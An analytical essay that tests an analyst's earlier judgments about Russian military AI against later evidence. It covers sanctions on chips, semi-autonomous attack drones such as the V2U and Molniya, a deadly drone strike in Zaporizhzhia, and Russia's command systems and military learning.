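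Bendett and colleagues nevertheless report that by 2021 the military was acquiring the vehicle for combat and engineering battalions. In April of that year, the ministry announced a unit of 20 vehicles to study over several years how to use them in combat. Some Russian analysts thought the vehicle was suitable only for reconnaissance or small conflicts, since heavy artillery would destroy it in a major battle. Anisimov had expected that unmanned ground systems would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He proposed using them alongside other troops to storm fixed positions, with repair crews nearby.

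Konaev argued that Russia tests new weapons in combat sooner than the United States does, because it tolerates more risk or perhaps cares less about the laws of war. She thought the military benefited even from testing the Uran-9, which performed poorly, because it learned what it had to change. Soldiers also gained experience working with robots, and data from such tests could help train new algorithms.

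The first part of this is convincing, because Anisimov's list is the kind of knowledge that a test range had failed to provide. A public video had shown the Uran-9 on an open field, firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only at a standstill. The point about data is weaker, because recordings help train an algorithm only if someone collects them systematically and labels what they show. According to CSIS, the Russian military did not launch a systematic effort to collect data from unmanned operations until 2025, seven years after it announced the Syrian trial. Syria was also an easy test in one important way, since Russia's opponents there had no sophisticated air defences and little ability to interfere with its drones.

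### Information operations

In March 2018 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, said that AI would help Russia contest the information environment and win cyber wars. Konaev and Bendett give an example of what Russia had already done in eastern Ukraine. Families of Ukrainian soldiers received texts saying their sons had died. When the families called or texted, the soldiers received another message telling them to retreat and live. Artillery then struck the place where Russian-backed separatists had detected a surge in phone activity. The operation combined deception, electronic warfare and artillery, and it could have worked without AI.

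When Russian attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015, a person had to carry out the attack on each substation, but in 2016 malicious code could find and switch the circuit breakers by itself. Konaev accurately presented this as a sign of growing automation in cyberattacks, but code that follows a script does not have to learn anything. She and Bendett also wrote that Russian influence campaigns had used machine learning to tailor propaganda to people's race, ideology and location. They did not say whose software this was, and it may have belonged to the social media companies. Russian operatives had created their thousands of fake and stolen accounts by hand.

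Konaev and Bendett expected AI to produce fake accounts and text on a large scale. They also imagined a scenario in which a forged video of American soldiers committing atrocities set off unrest in an occupied city. They pointed to a May 2019 paper from Samsung's laboratory in Moscow, whose engineers had animated a face from a single photograph. The paper showed that the technique existed and that people in Moscow understood it, but not that the Russian military had it. In 2021 Konaev was more guarded, writing that it remained to be seen how machine learning would strengthen Russian cyber warfare.

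### The "AI superpower" argument

Konaev's claim that Russia "does not need to be an AI superpower" follows from her account of how it plans to fight. NATO forces depend on their networks, and Russia already has strong means of attacking them. Modest AI could make those attacks faster. A jamming unit that disorganised an enemy headquarters at the right moment could affect the fighting well beyond its own part of the battlefield.

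Konaev considered plans for using a technology "equally consequential" to progress in the technology itself, which gives too much weight to plans for machines the army did not have. To affect a war, a weapon has to exist in quantity, with trained crews, spare parts and communications that survive jamming. Four Okhotnik prototypes and a trial unit of 20 Uran-9s fall far short of that. Articles in Russian military journals show what officers want but do not show that a brigade can do it. Konaev partly anticipated this objection when she expressed doubts about heavy drones and ground vehicles.

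Konaev's argument is stronger without the showpiece weapons. The artillery strikes of 2014 needed only cheap drones and a quick way to pass on coordinates. CSIS describes a later Russian program based on the same idea, Glaz/Groza, which turns drone footage into targeting data and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Russian developers have also adapted AI models that American, Chinese and European companies made freely available, which lets Russia use AI without leading in it. But civilian engineers and volunteers produced much of the most useful software, while the ministry's ambitious command systems fell short. Konaev was right that narrow tools could matter more than leadership in AI, though the official programs she studied gave little indication of who would build those tools. Russia has used them against Ukraine, so it is not yet clear how well the approach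 would work against the United States and NATO, the opponents she had in mind.

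## How the war in Ukraine tests her judgments

In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Konaev told Fortune that sanctions on computer chips could hinder Russia's ability to build the autonomous drones and surveillance systems it was developing (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*). She also said AI researchers were generally reluctant to do military work, just as few engineers in Silicon Valley wanted to work for the Pentagon. She expected Huawei to win more of the Russian market. A Russian industry association had just reported that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left the country. Three weeks later, Bendett (2022) wrote in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* that sanctions and emigration had hit the high-tech economy hard and that the effects might last for years.

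In March 2023, Konaev and Daniels assessed the Russian army as a whole in *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia*. They argued that it had shown "limited openness to new tactics or new technologies", which they blamed on bad leadership and terrible morale. They noted that the same army had been much more adaptable in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria from 2015. By September their view had shifted. In a passage that the Atlantic Council quotes, they wrote that the Russian military was battered and inefficient but could still learn. They called the process "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome", but said it was showing results.

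The most likely reason for the change is the fighting that summer. In March their main evidence was Russia's failed attempt to seize Kyiv and its slow recovery. The second essay, *The Russians Are Getting Better* (CNAS, 2023), opens with the situation in September, when Russia was on the defensive and Ukraine had needed three months of combat, with heavy losses, to start breaking through some of its lines. Trenches and minefields can stop an attacker even if the defender has learned nothing new. But Kofman's *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024) also found that Russian forces had become more flexible and effective in defence that year, although they kept taking heavy losses in counterattacks.

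Russia had probably begun some of this learning before outsiders could see it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia adapts military strategy, posing new challenges for Ukraine and Western allies* (2025) summarises a later Foreign Affairs article, which found that by early 2023 Russia had built a system for learning from combat that involved arms makers, universities and soldiers of all ranks. If so, the March essay was a fair account of the war's first year but missed a change already under way.

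Konaev also wrote a September 2023 report for CNA on AI in the war, which this account does not use. Web and news searches found no statements by her from 2025 or 2026, so the comparisons with later evidence below are not hers.

### Foreign chips

Most of the electronics that Russian weapons need are ordinary commercial products, which makes sanctions on them hard to enforce. An American company might sell a processor to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller in China, and a front company then ships it to Russia. *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a study of 106 Russian companies and institutions by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur, estimates that over 6,000 companies have supplied Russia with about $4 billion worth of restricted chips since 2022. India is another route, and Indian firms shipped more than $416 million worth of computer equipment and servers to Russia in 2024.

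China's role looks larger when measured by the imports that pass through it than by the parts its companies make. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, uses a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons. It identifies 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total, yet about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China in 2023, according to Kontur. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI software, so her figures show where the hardware comes from but not how many drones use AI.

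Russia's dependence on China has grown during the war. In CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*, Wesley Bailey and Daniel Byman examined goods that the G7 considers most important to the Russian war effort, such as semiconductors and machine tools. China supplied 54.3 percent of Russia's imports of these goods in 2022 and 84.6 percent in 2025, when its share was worth $4.21 billion. Western parts still reach Russia through China, so Russian engineers do not have to redesign their weapons around Chinese parts.

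Kontur reports that sanctioned microelectronics cost twice as much as before the war and that new technology arrives late. This supports Konaev's cautious judgment in 2022 that sanctions "could hinder" Russia, though they have not stopped production. CNAS (2024) similarly found that the war and sanctions were constraining Russian AI "to a certain extent". Tighter enforcement might have achieved more, since 38 of the 106 organisations in Kontur's study were not under sanctions anywhere.

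Sanctions probably limit AI in small drones less than in larger projects. A computer that can recognise objects in video costs a few hundred dollars, and doubling that price will not make a weapon unaffordable. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* argues on similar grounds that computing power is not very important for military AI and that Russia is competitive in the field. The argument is more convincing for drones than for large language models, which take a great deal of computing power to train. According to Sokolov, Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 provides for AI in nuclear forces, space systems, air defence and communications. Some of that work may need hardware that is much harder to smuggle in quantity.

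Konaev's forecast about Huawei remains untested. Bondar describes the company's cooperation with Russian universities, Sberbank and the security company Kaspersky, but gives no figures for Huawei's market share or recruitment since the invasion.

### Engineers

Konaev's remark about reluctant engineers is also hard to test without figures on where Russian AI specialists work. But during the war Russia has been able to obtain military software without persuading its best researchers to join a defence laboratory. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, began in the garages of volunteer engineers. Bondar reports that the state paid to expand production after the drone had proved effective at the front.

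Civilian products offer another way around the problem. The drone maker ZALA Aero sells software called IRRA that searches aerial video for fires or faults in energy infrastructure. An operator of the company's Lancet, a drone that dives into its target, said he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" during the final approach. Bondar infers from the name that Ira and IRRA are the same software. If she is right, engineers who improved a tool for spotting fires may also have improved a weapon, regardless of their views on military work.

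AI can now also do some of the work of missing specialists. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, describes a report by the American company Anthropic that found Russian operators handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Konaev may well have been right that engineers were reluctant, but their reluctance has proved a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2022, so her judgment needs amending. The CRINK Alliance Project found that the loss of IT workers still matters.

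### Drones that choose targets

Konaev found in 2021 that people remotely operated all Russian drones beyond the prototype stage. That is no longer true, though the most common form of autonomy is limited to the last moments of an attack. In the basic Molniya, the operator chooses a target and locks the camera onto it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone's software keeps following the moving object that stands out from the background, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Bondar reports that all mass-produced versions have this feature and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the much more expensive Lancets.

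The V2U, another small attack drone, may be more autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found modems for mobile phone networks in V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. They navigated with a laser altimeter and images of the terrain, and carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer that can run image recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

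A missing modem rules out remote control during the flight, but it does not show that the drone chose its target. Like a cruise missile, a drone without a radio can fly to a point that someone selected before launch. The drones' recognition software and behaviour are stronger evidence that they choose targets. Bondar writes that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us intercepted the following month still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, though she acknowledges that this is an inference. Kontur found no recorded use of Russian drone swarms in practice.

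The best-known case involved a Molniya. On 6 July 2026 a drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of Ukrainian investigators for The New York Times. They believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and that near the end it was to pick the exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The evidence comes from several parties:

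| Evidence | Who established it |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
| Two other drones recovered in Ukraine contained a Jetson Orin | New York Times reporters photographed the computers, and Nvidia identified them |
| The drone that struck the city contained terrain images and code for recognising targets | Ukrainian officials and experts |

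Nvidia's confirmation establishes which computer was in the two recovered drones, but the claim about target selection depends mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone also hit a wall before reaching the gas station, so the strike is poor evidence of how well the system can find a propane tank. The Ukrainian account is still plausible, because the investigators had the wreckage and the hardware fits their description.

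Specialists disagree about what to call such a weapon. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track certain objects. Bondar said the deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. In early 2025 she had told Nover, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. Kontur, writing more than three months after the strike, still knew of no fully autonomous Russian drones and listed the V2U among those with elements of autonomy. The dispute is partly about definitions. If a person chooses the gas station and the software chooses the tank, the drone is autonomous only in choosing the tank.

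Anna Nadibaidze, whose pre-war study warned against taking Russian claims at face value, urged similar caution about the strike. In Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), a podcast interview, she argues that the "killer robot" label misses what matters about it. She thinks Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia is ahead in using AI-powered drones. Both could be right, since Beskrestnov was discussing the V2U and new Molniyas, while Nadibaidze was discussing military AI as a whole.

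Konaev's doubts about heavy combat drones have held up much better than her description of the fleet. The Russian company Kronshtadt promised to give operators of its large Orion drone AI assistance and to build a new aircraft, the Grom, that would direct a swarm. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage found none of the advanced computers that onboard AI would normally need. The Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar reports that by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

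### Command and control

Konaev expected AI to strengthen what Russian forces already did well, including reconnaissance and artillery. Russian military specialists' ratings of the technology's readiness suggest where this is possible. Their scale runs from 1, for basic research, to 9, for equipment that has worked in real operations. According to a CSIS study of Russian command and control, they place computer vision, signal analysis and the combining of sensor data between level 6, which is still a prototype, and level 9. They place text analysis only at levels 1 to 3.

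Weak text analysis matters because commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Software that spots vehicles in drone video does not shorten that work. The Russian armed forces have no certified AI tools for analysing military texts, according to CSIS, although developers could adapt commercial language models for the purpose.

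The military has also started to collect the data that better recognition software would need. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. The system links each operator's video to a personal identification number, which should make results harder to exaggerate, and the recordings go into datasets for training AI. Much of what is known about the system comes from a ministry video that CSIS considers probable propaganda. The video is reasonable evidence that the project exists, but not that the data are complete or accurate.

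Faster software also depends on working communications, as Konaev and Bendett warned in 2019. Russian units had been using Starlink, the American satellite internet service, without permission. Bailey and Byman report that when its owner, SpaceX, cut them off in February 2026, the Russian replacement could not cover the front or handle drone video. They also found no sign that Russia was using AI to process satellite images for targeting. Russia has only about six imaging satellites of its own, too few to supply enough images to train such software.

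Even with good data and a working link, someone has to approve the strike. Staff in one Russian regiment told military researchers that waiting for approval was the main delay between finding a target and attacking it. The battalion usually holds that authority, so a company commander who sees a target must ask permission. Ukraine often lets companies, platoons or even squads decide. Russia's targeting software has shortened other parts of the process but has not changed who may give the order.

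Konaev's view of AI as an amplifier has therefore held for drone reconnaissance and artillery, but it cannot yet be tested for electronic warfare. Russian specialists rate signal analysis among the mature fields, but that rating does not show whether AI has made jamming units more effective in combat. Konaev correctly expected Russia to use AI in information operations, since the CRINK Alliance Project reports that Russian networks use language models and deepfakes to spread disinformation abroad. The project's report does not measure whether this changes what people believe.

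### Rigidity and learning

Evidence about Russian institutions supports both essays Konaev wrote with Daniels. Bailey and Byman describe a military that rewards loyalty over competence, concentrates decisions at the top and teaches officers to memorise rather than think for themselves. New methods appear in elite units and spread slowly. Svod, a system meant to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, is an example. Belousov announced it in August 2025, with frontline trials planned for that autumn. In mid-2026 CSIS still considered it underdeveloped and not widely available.

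Other researchers put more weight on what has changed. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* describes a "hybrid learning system" as Russia's most important military innovation since 2022, ahead of any weapon or tactic. Drone training is one example. In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, a volunteer group that has since opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. Its courses last two to three months and have trained thousands of people, according to Bondar.

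The defence ministry then copied the idea. In August 2024 it created Rubicon, a unit whose members fight and teach. Rubicon took in experienced volunteer drone teams, and Ukrainian units noticed better Russian coordination and more attacks on their supply lines and communications. In 2025 Russia established a separate branch for unmanned systems, with Rubicon as its leading formation. Training elsewhere is much weaker, and Bondar reports that some contract soldiers go to the front after only three weeks.

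Chinese supplies helped Rubicon, but they may have mattered less than Bailey and Byman suggest. Its operators used drones that receive commands through a long optical fibre, which jamming cannot disrupt. Bailey and Byman argue that the unit depended on Chinese fibre because Ukrainian strikes had closed Russia's only fibre plant. Those strikes came in April 2025, eight months after Belousov ordered the unit's creation, so they cannot explain how the unit started. But they help explain why Russia later bought fibre from China despite a 150 percent price increase.

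RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* helps reconcile these accounts by contrasting Russia's flexibility in tactics with its rigidity at the operational level, where commanders plan whole campaigns. A workshop can alter a drone in weeks, and instructors can teach the change in the next course. Giving junior officers authority to order strikes is harder because their superiors have to give up control. The March 2023 judgment needs amending because Russian forces have since adopted new drones and tactics on a large scale. The September judgment has held, including its emphasis on losses. By mid-2026 Russia had suffered about 1.4 million casualties, according to CSIS, and Putin had reportedly conceded that his forces were advancing more slowly than he wanted.
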